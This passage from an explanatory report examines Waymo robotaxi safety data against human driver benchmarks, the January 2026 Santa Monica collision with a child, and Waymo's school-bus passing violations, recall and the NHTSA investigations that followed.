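| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.49 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as the IIHS figure. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference. Most of the rest is probably because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the places where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a taxi in downtown San Francisco faces more hazards per mile than a commuter in the suburbs. But it also gives Waymo's analysts more choices, and here those choices make human drivers look worse.

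The comparison least favorable to Waymo that these numbers allow is between its full count of injury crashes, including minor ones that nobody would have reported to the police, and the low human rates in the IIHS study. Even then, with none of Waymo's adjustments, its injury crash rate is about 55 percent lower than the human rate overall and 47 percent lower in San Francisco. The true reduction is probably much closer to 80 percent.

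### California counts every contact

The CPUC publishes a much broader count, which includes any contact, however slight. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California from July to September 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, according to Hubbard. It had reported 291 in the previous quarter, when its cars drove fewer miles. The new rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the CPUC has published figures.

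Some of the improvement could come from the increase in empty driving, if the empty cars were mostly on quiet streets. But collisions also fell by about 29 percent per ride, which extra empty miles cannot explain.

The 6.0 crashes per million miles include minor collisions that people rarely report to the police, such as those that only scratch a bumper, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.06 for human drivers in the IIHS study. In 41 percent of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo has reported to NHTSA, the impact changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mile an hour. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 18 percent of Waymo's crashes to the police. If the same share applied in California, the rate would be about 1.1 per million miles, close to the 1.28 they found for earlier years.

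In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report the most minor collisions, so a later fall in the total number of federal crash reports would not show that the cars had become safer. Companies still have to report every injury and every airbag deployment, which is one reason Waymo uses those outcomes.

### What can the mileage prove about deaths?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's 271 million miles support only a limited conclusion. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles off the freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle in a crash separately. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

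If a fleet has had none, luck becomes an unlikely explanation once it has driven far enough that human drivers would be expected to have had three. That distance is about 136 million miles, and Waymo has driven twice that far. When the expected number is three, the chance of seeing zero is 5 percent, which is the usual threshold.

The required distance grows with every fatal crash, including those that another driver causes. The fleet would need about 215 million miles with one fatal crash and about 286 million with two, which is slightly more than Waymo had driven by June.

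Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It counts them under "serious injury or worse," a category with only about three crashes, so at most three of the crashes Waymo has classified can have been fatal. Zero or one fatal crash would be significantly better than the human rate, but three would not, because average drivers would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

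Even zero deaths would not support a claim of 95 percent fewer deaths. With six expected, zero would rule out a reduction of less than about half, but it would not show whether the reduction was 60 percent or 95 percent.

The more familiar national rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles. It counts people killed rather than vehicles involved, and it includes freeways, so it is a less suitable comparison for Waymo's driving. At that rate, one would expect about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, and a fleet would need to drive between 250 million and 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower.

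Waymo's researchers have also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with the company's software, the Waymo Driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes with familiar causes, such as speeding or drunk driving, but it can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only a robotaxi would make.

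### Is the average driver too low a bar?

Human crash rates include crashes by drivers who are drunk, texting or asleep. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site critical of car-dependent cities, called the human safety bar "way too low" in its coverage of the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues similarly write that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe," and that it is also legitimate to ask how robotaxis compare with how well a person could drive.

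The right comparison depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether Waymo's cars will reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers now on its streets, including the bad ones. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo home needs a stricter benchmark, and nobody has a good one. Police record which drivers in crashes were drunk, but there is no reliable count of the miles sober people drive.

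Professional drivers might be a fairer standard for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while those of Cruise, then its main rival, crashed much more often, so one company's safety record can't be assumed to apply to another. Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles under the permit in question, and the data is now old, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

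### Does Waymo have easier roads?

Quartz (2026) reported that analysts consider the data limited because Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The cars also drive in places with almost no snow. The benchmark partly accounts for this because its human drivers use the same kinds of street in the same mild climates. But it can't adjust for daily weather, time of day or day of the week, because human mileage data aren't broken down that way.

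The missing adjustment for time of day probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, and the share of driving that Waymo's fleet does overnight is about four times the average person's, according to Waymo research reported by Autonomous Vehicle International. Adjusting for this would raise the human crash rate used as the benchmark.

The effect of speed limits on the comparison is harder to judge. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8 percent of human crashes. Slow streets make serious injuries less likely, but they also have more intersections and pedestrians. Waymo's weighting by neighborhood should account for some of this difference.

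### Do empty cars make the record look better?

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's reportable crashes were empty. An empty car can still injure someone in a crash, but there are fewer people to hurt. Jang calculated that empty vehicles account for about 42 percent of the difference between robotaxi crashes and human crashes in how often they cause an injury.

This makes Waymo's injury rates look better, and the effect may matter more now that nearly 48 percent of its miles in California carry no passenger. But it does not explain the lower number of crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 63 percent fewer reportable crashes in which nobody was hurt. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer crashes that set them off.

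A more demanding test is to count crashes per mile traveled with a passenger. Because 48 percent of Waymo's miles are empty, its cars drive about 1.9 miles for every mile they carry someone. Even so, with an injury crash rate 82 percent lower than that of human drivers, they would have about 66 percent fewer injury crashes than if their passengers had driven themselves the same distance. Waymo says that its cars could cause a net increase in crashes only if they raised total traffic by more than 80 percent. The threshold is actually higher, because at that crash rate they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced.

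### Freeways, new cities and new cars

None of these results shows how safe Waymo is on freeways. Waymo did not carry passengers on freeways in driverless cars during the IIHS study, and its own benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo plans a separate freeway comparison once it has enough miles. That will take longer because its cars stayed off freeways for more than two months until the end of July 2026, then stopped using them again in November.

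Waymo's figures also cover only Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They leave out Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Miami and Nashville. In September 2025, Waymo left out Atlanta because its cars had driven too few miles there (Waymo, 2025).

Small samples make the results for some cities unreliable. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its lack of serious crashes in Atlanta is also weak evidence. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

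At the average benchmark rate, human drivers would be expected to have three serious crashes in about 14 million miles. The four cities added in February had roughly 250 cars in September, which together would need nearly ten months to drive that far. Until then, the case that they are safe in Dallas or Orlando depends on the same software having worked well elsewhere rather than on local measurements. That inference is reasonable, since the reduction in crashes appears in five rather different cities.

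Waymo also combines crashes from all its hardware and software since driverless service began, so its figures don't separate the sixth-generation system from the fifth. Waymo says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for a firm result, and that it tests each new version against its own safety criteria before release. There are too few serious crashes to split, but with 183 injury crashes on record, Waymo could soon publish a useful comparison for less severe ones.

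### Dangerous behavior without a crash

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. If a robotaxi blocks an intersection and delays an ambulance, the crash data won't include any harm to the waiting patient. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus doesn't affect the crash rate unless it hits someone. When a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the child's injuries were minor, so the collision would count as an injury crash but not a serious one.

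Waymo points out that it counts crashes in which someone hits one of its cars after an unexpected stop, but that answers only part of the criticism. Crash rates are a good measure of harm that has already happened often enough to count. Dangerous but rare driving behavior can continue for years before it affects those rates, so regulators also investigate individual incidents and traffic violations.

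### Would the results carry over to London?

Waymo wants to launch in London, where the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the mayor, has examined its safety claims. Before a June 2026 hearing, the Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026) reported two objections from skeptics, that comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers are misleading and that robotaxis have not driven enough miles. The second objection is now out of date for injuries on American city streets but still applies to deaths.

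The Assembly's transport committee also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency when robotaxis arrived there. He questioned the operators' "bold safety claims," according to the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee was "unconvinced" that results from American cities would necessarily apply to London's complex road network.

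Tumlin's challenge has merit because the choice of benchmark makes the most difference in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. But neither study found that Waymo's cars crashed more than human drivers did.

The committee's doubt is well founded. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo launches later. London has narrower streets and far more cyclists than Phoenix, and its traffic drives on the left. British drivers also have a much lower death rate per mile than American ones, so if Waymo's cars performed as well in London as in Los Angeles, their improvement over local drivers would be smaller.

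## What happened when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica?

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, its car braked so quickly that it hit her at less than half the speed an attentive human driver would have. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before she appeared.

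### The morning of the crash

The fullest account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video from a school security camera and the car's cameras. The car was a Jaguar with Waymo's fifth-generation system. At about 8:30 a.m., it had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school on Pearl Street. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody aboard. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

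Five vehicles had lined up for the stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She moved toward the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that would have hidden her from the Waymo until she came out.

The Waymo was traveling at 17 miles an hour. It braked and hit the child near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost crossed its path. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the curb.

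A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived. Police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). First responders checked her with a parent present and reported no injuries, but Waymo later told NHTSA that she had minor ones. She did not need an ambulance.

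NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation five days after the crash, says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later described a line of vehicles, which is probably more accurate because its investigators had the video. The difference matters because a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning is an obvious sign that children may be getting out.

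The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone ended about 40 feet before it. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) concluded that the car was "likely going over the speed limit moments before the crash." That is possible, but the NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give the car's speed inside the school zone. The car probably started braking about 30 feet after leaving the zone, and it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in that distance with gentle acceleration.

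### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her. Waymo said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict." It represents an imaginary driver who is never drunk or tired and never looks away from a developing danger. Waymo (2022) introduced it with two papers, one on how quickly people respond and one on how well they avoid crashes.

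The model starts timing the driver's response when something surprising happens, and the response time varies with the situation, according to The Robot Report. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo's researchers based these times on human drivers who had their eyes on the road when the danger arose. The imaginary driver then brakes increasingly hard, up to a maximum, and can also swerve, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

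No real driver is always this attentive, so the model sets a high standard for reactions, and someone glancing at a phone would probably have done worse. But Waymo can make the imaginary driver faster or slower by changing the response time, and its post doesn't disclose the response time it used or how far away the girl was when she came into view. Without those figures, outsiders can't reproduce the 14-mph result. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said Waymo should release the video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

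The most important assumption is that a driver in "this same situation" would already be traveling at 17 mph when the girl appeared. Waymo designed the model to test how well a driver responds to a danger someone else has created, so it can't show whether a careful person would have been driving at that speed.

In June, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model called ReD, for "Reference Driver," which it developed with Delft University of Technology and published in *Nature Communications*. Waymo calls it a "careful, competent human driver benchmark for collision avoidance," but still uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes once a conflict arises. In what appears to be an earlier version of the paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), four of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Waymo, which also paid for part of Delft's research.

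### How much did the braking help?

The distance a car needs to slow down depends on the squares of its speeds before and after braking:

distance = (starting speed² − final speed²) ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Hard braking on a dry road can slow a car at about 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, or 17.5 mph every second. At that rate, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.6 seconds and 10.6 feet. The actual time and distance were probably slightly greater, because brakes take a moment to reach full force.

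A moving car's energy also depends on the square of its speed. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph left the Waymo with only 12 percent of its energy. At 14 mph, it would still have had 68 percent, more than five times as much.

That large difference in energy comes from a small difference in reaction time. If the imaginary driver braked as hard as the Waymo but hit the girl at 14 mph, the driver must have started braking about seven feet later, which at 17 mph is just over a quarter of a second. A computer could quite plausibly react that much faster than an attentive person.

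The NTSB confirmed the 17 mph figure in its preliminary report, but the speed at contact is Waymo's own figure. The agency's finding that the car stopped almost immediately supports it. After contact, the car would have needed another foot and a half to stop from 6 mph, and about eight feet from 14 mph.

The car therefore came very close to missing her. If it had approached at any speed below about 15.9 mph and braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. The speed limit in the zone it had just left was 15 mph.

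| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at contact | Energy compared with the actual crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph | 1 |
| Waymo's car, driving more slowly | 15 mph | Stops in time | None |
| Attentive person, according to Waymo | 17 mph | 14 mph | 5.4 times |
| The same person, driving more slowly | 10 mph | Stops in time | None |
| The same person at the speed limit | 25 mph | About 25 mph | 17 times |

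The last two rows extend Waymo's estimate to other speeds. A person driving at 25 mph would probably have reached the girl before starting to brake. A person with a one-second reaction time could have stopped in time from about 14 mph, and 10 mph would have been slow enough for almost any reaction time.

These calculations assume that the girl appeared at the same distance ahead of the car each time. But a slower car would have been farther from her when she ran out, so she might have crossed safely in front of it.

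### Was the car cautious enough?

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26001 to find out whether the car drove with "appropriate caution" near a school during drop-off, with children nearby. It plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they obey the speed limits there, and what the car did after the collision.

The fast braking can't show whether the car was being cautious, because it began after the girl appeared. By then, the car's speed and its distance from the line of vehicles had already determined how much room it had to stop. A driver with slower reactions can compensate by approaching more slowly.

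Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in self-driving car safety, told Axios that a careful, competent person would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of drop-off or taking another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he also objects to companies calling crashes unavoidable without considering how a careful driver would have responded to the risk beforehand.

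The suggestion about another route is less convincing here, because the car had just brought a passenger to that street. But the drop-off strengthens Koopman's main point, because there were warning signs before the girl stepped out. The car had stopped right in front of the school moments earlier, and NHTSA's document mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area.

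Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, defended Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The car was traveling 8 mph below the limit at the crash site, and a person driving at that limit could have seriously injured or killed the girl.

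Koopman and Riggs compare the car with different drivers. If Waymo's figures are right, the car did better than most people would have at 17 mph or faster. But it probably did worse than a careful parent who expected children to run out and drove past the line at 10 mph.

The careful parent is a reasonable standard near a school because driving 300 feet at 10 mph instead of 17 adds only about eight seconds to a trip. Waymo could require this of its entire fleet with a software update, while a school has no way to make every parent slow down. Even at 10 mph, the cars couldn't always stop if a child ran out a few feet ahead. They also can't drive that slowly past every parked vehicle in a city, but Waymo can learn in advance where the schools are and when children arrive.

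Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes with pedestrians is some evidence of caution, since slowing down early prevents crashes. But that rate doesn't measure how well the cars drive around schools at drop-off, when far more children are present than on an average street.

### Where do the investigations stand?

NHTSA's investigation, PE26001, covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the fifth-generation system, although its opening document lists only this one crash. The agency sent Waymo twelve requests. It asked how often each car had driven through a school zone or stopped in one for a passenger, and how Waymo maps the zones and determines their speed limits. It also asked for documents on how the cars recognize children and groups of children, and for video starting 30 seconds before the crash.

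That video should show how fast the car left the 15-mph zone and what it could have detected before the girl appeared. Matthew Schwall, Waymo's senior director of safety, signed the company's reply, but the public copy contains NHTSA's questions without the answers.

The preliminary evaluation still appears to be open as of December 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned it on November 9 without reporting an outcome. NHTSA's eight-month target passed in late September.

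The NTSB still listed the crash as under investigation in September. Waymo and the Santa Monica police are parties to that investigation, and the police were conducting their own review in March, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also met with Waymo to review the crash, KQED reported. Some critics called for suspending the service, while some local advocates defended Waymo, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

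Waymo has not announced any change to how its cars approach schools in response to the crash. NHTSA asked Waymo for details of any relevant software changes it had made in the previous three years or might introduce within the next 120 days, so Waymo may have told the agency about a change it has not made public.

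## Why did Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, and did the recall fix it?

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo traced a dozen of these violations to a software change from August 2025, and it recalled 3,067 cars to correct the fault. In Austin, where the violations are best documented, they became much rarer after the fix but did not stop. At least one later violation happened because a remote assistance agent gave the car a wrong answer.

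### What the law requires

All 50 states have laws against passing a stopped school bus, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that drivers in Texas must stop when a bus has its lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus moves again. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the left side of the bus. On a road with no divider, the rule applies to traffic in both directions.

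Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), said Waymo's cars treated school buses like stop signs and that some did not stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A driver at a stop sign can go after a brief stop if the way is clear, but must stay stopped for a school bus because a child may be about to walk out from in front of it.

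### From an Atlanta video to a recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus, and the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired a video of it that month (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). The car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down the road past the bus's left side.

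As the Waymo car drove around the stopped bus, it passed close to students getting off. It also passed the stop arm and the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children where the driver can see them. NHTSA described the maneuver in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on October 17. The agency had only this one report, but it thought similar incidents had likely happened before because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

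The Austin school district soon found Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses, which carry cameras that film passing vehicles. A contractor screens the footage, and the district's police decide whether to mail the vehicle's owner a ticket, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

The Atlanta case prompted Austin ISD to look for Waymos in its footage. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the cameras had recorded 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, according to the station's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

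Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 that software updates were in place to solve the problem. The district's lawyer replied on November 20 that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter. Austin ISD wrote that in one of them, a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Waymo refused the district's demand that it keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

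The cars in those five violations may still have had the old software, because Waymo began installing the update on November 5 and finished on November 17. The violations therefore do not prove that the update failed. If the cars did have the old software, Waymo had reassured the district too early.

On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would stop driving during school bus hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for the fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's internal safety board decided on a recall on December 2. The company announced the recall three days later and said it believed the fixes it had already made were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

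### What the recall corrected

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to stay out of the way of "priority vehicles," which include public buses and school buses. A car that is keeping a bus from moving is supposed to clear the way.

This caused no known trouble around school buses until the software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was holding up the bus and drive on to get out of the way, even though the stop arm was still out.

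The car must have recognized the bus to make this mistake. The fault was in its prediction and the rule it applied next. With the update, the car prioritizes staying stopped for flashing lights or a stop arm over clearing the way.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo does not name the city. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but it may be a different case, because NHTSA said that car stopped first. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and a safety committee approved an urgent update on October 30.

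Phil Koopman, the self-driving safety specialist who criticized Waymo over the Santa Monica crash, had asked whether the cars had always passed stopped school buses or had only just started. If the behavior was new, he wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Waymo had driven its millions of earlier safe miles on different software, and that record had not predicted how the cars would treat school buses. Waymo says the behavior was new in the case of the recalled defect. An update meant to improve predictions had disrupted a rule that previously worked, and a later update could do the same to another rule.

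But the August software cannot explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from September 25 to November 14. Austin's cameras had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven probably had some other cause. Some may have happened before mid-September, when most of the fleet received the new software.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations going back to May 2025. Any in the spring came before the August software. The recall update also included "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around school buses, which may have addressed some of these violations, but Waymo did not describe the enhancements.

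### Six vehicles pass a bus on East Oltorf Street

In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he told School Transportation News.

The best documented of the later violations happened on January 12, 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped to pick up students in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

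An empty Waymo Jaguar, coming the other way in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop. While it stood there, three vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No."

The Waymo passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus without a crash, and the Waymo was the only one the NTSB identified as self-driving.

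The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The agent's answer was clearly wrong, but it was not the only failure.

The first problem was that the software could not tell with enough confidence whether the bus's signals were on, even in good light and after the car had stopped for the bus. Other vehicles driving past may have lowered its confidence further. Waymo told the Austin station KXAN that it was testing with the district's buses to understand their lighting patterns, which suggests that the company also saw a problem with how its software recognized the signals.

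The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake. A strobing light is dark for part of each cycle, so someone who saw only a single image or a short clip might think it was off. That is only a guess, and it would not explain how the agent missed the stop arms.

Waymo's driving rules also let one agent's "No" release a car that had correctly stopped, a separate problem from the one it had fixed in November. Waiting unnecessarily delays traffic for a minute or so, but a car that goes when it shouldn't may hit a child. The car should therefore probably stay where it is until the bus moves, or at least until a second agent agrees that it can go.

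In the January case, the car stopped and stayed stopped while it waited for an answer, as it was meant to after the November update. The case is therefore weak evidence that the recalled defect remained, but it shows that the update alone could not keep the cars from passing stopped school buses.

Much less is known about the later cases. On January 14, another Waymo had an incident with a bus on a special-needs route. On March 25, one passed a bus that had stopped for students, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Neither agency has published a cause for either incident. If the March car passed the bus without an agent's advice, that case would be stronger evidence against the fix than the January 12 case.

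### How many violations were there?

News reports of the number of violations in Austin range from 19 to 25, mostly because they were written at different times. CBS News reported 20 in early December. On January 14, the school district gave a total of 24, the most recent on January 12, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. The district had issued 25 tickets by March 9, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

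| Date of count | Violations in Austin | Latest one included |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2025 | 19 | November 14 |
| Early December 2025 | 20 | Not reported |
| January 14, 2026 | 24 | January 12 |
| March 9, 2026 | 25 | Probably January 14 |
| End of March 2026 | At least 26 | March 25 |

The last row adds the March 25 case to the number of tickets. KXAN counted 22 in January, two fewer than the district, because it counted only the videos it had. Children were visible in seven of those videos. Reuters was still using 19 in November 2026, a year after the district first reported that figure.

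Reuters reported six violations in Atlanta, while Blad's article reported nine. Both counts are probably incomplete. Koopman pointed out that reports from Atlanta depend on someone witnessing the violation, whereas Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses.

Recorded violations in Austin fell by about two-thirds after the update. The cameras had recorded about 1.5 a week before it. Between the update and the end of March, they recorded about seven in roughly 15 weeks of school, or one every two weeks.

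Waymo says it has received no citations since March. At the earlier rate of one every two weeks, it would have received about ten in the roughly 20 weeks of school between April and early November. If Waymo's statement is right and Austin kept enforcing the law as before, the cars must have improved again in the spring.

### Why NHTSA opened a second investigation

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The query covers 2,895 cars with the fifth-generation system, slightly fewer than the recall covered, probably because some recalled cars have left the fleet. Those 2,895 cars are nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

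NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

This is hard to reconcile with Austin's figures, which show about 19 violations before the update and seven after it. If NHTSA counted all 19 earlier violations, it must know of at least 20 later ones, most of which cannot have come from the district's published counts.

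The most likely explanation is that NHTSA counts more kinds of incidents in more places. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on December 3, covered every allegation Waymo knew of nationwide that one of its cars had passed a school bus that had its stop arm out, was about to load, or had just finished unloading. It included allegations that hadn't led to a police ticket, which would also explain how NHTSA could find many incidents while Waymo received few citations.

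The filing lists only eight citations from the Austin district. Bot Mutiny could not explain why the number is so much lower than 19. NHTSA may have listed only citations from after the update, since the public counts imply about seven in that period.

The update may have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it. Waymo finished installing it about 13 weeks into the 2025 school year, and about 35 more weeks of school had passed by the time NHTSA opened the query. If the agency's count covers that whole period, an unchanged weekly rate would put nearly three-quarters of the incidents after the update, and an even split would mean that the rate had fallen by over 60 percent. Waymo also had more cars on the road by the time of the query, in more cities.

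A lower rate may not satisfy NHTSA, though, because a recall is supposed to remove the defect. The agency closed an earlier investigation of hard braking by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after a similar software recall. Zoox had presented data "demonstrating a resolution of these hard braking incidents after the software update," NHTSA wrote. Waymo has evidently not yet persuaded the agency that its own recall resolved the school bus problem.

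In judging the recall, the causes of the later incidents will matter as much as their number. If the cars were still moving off to avoid blocking buses, the November update failed. If agents gave wrong answers or the cars could not see the signals, the update may have worked, but Waymo defined the problem too narrowly. NHTSA could seek a new or wider recall in either case.

### Does it matter if nobody was hurt?

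Waymo said in its recall report that the defect had caused no collisions, and that a car passing a bus could still use its full set of sensors to detect people and brake for them. The Texas Tribune reported that no Waymo had struck a child in Austin as of March 2026.

Both points are fair, but they are weak evidence of safety, because 25 illegal passes are far too few to measure the risk of a collision. Even if one pass in nine ended in a collision, a rate far higher than anyone believes, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 25. The Santa Monica crash also showed that even very fast braking cannot always prevent a collision.

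The comparison with human drivers is more useful to Waymo. NewsNation reported that by the time the district's cameras had caught Waymo cars 19 times, the district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025. That is about one Waymo violation for every 350 citations. Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, three on the same side of the road as the bus.

But human drivers also far outnumber Waymos. Koopman mentions a rough calculation that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than people's. A simple check suggests this is too high. Waymo had about 100 cars in Austin in the summer of 2025. At 190 miles a day each, they would drive about as far as 600 ordinary cars. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if about 200,000 ordinary cars were using the district's roads. For it to be ten times worse, there would have to be two million.

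Austin has about a million residents, so the truth is probably in between. Waymo's cars were likely worse than the average driver that fall, but not ten times worse. The gap would be smaller if the fleet had grown since the summer, and larger if the cars did much of their driving at night, when there are no school buses to pass. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would allow a much better comparison, but no answer is public.

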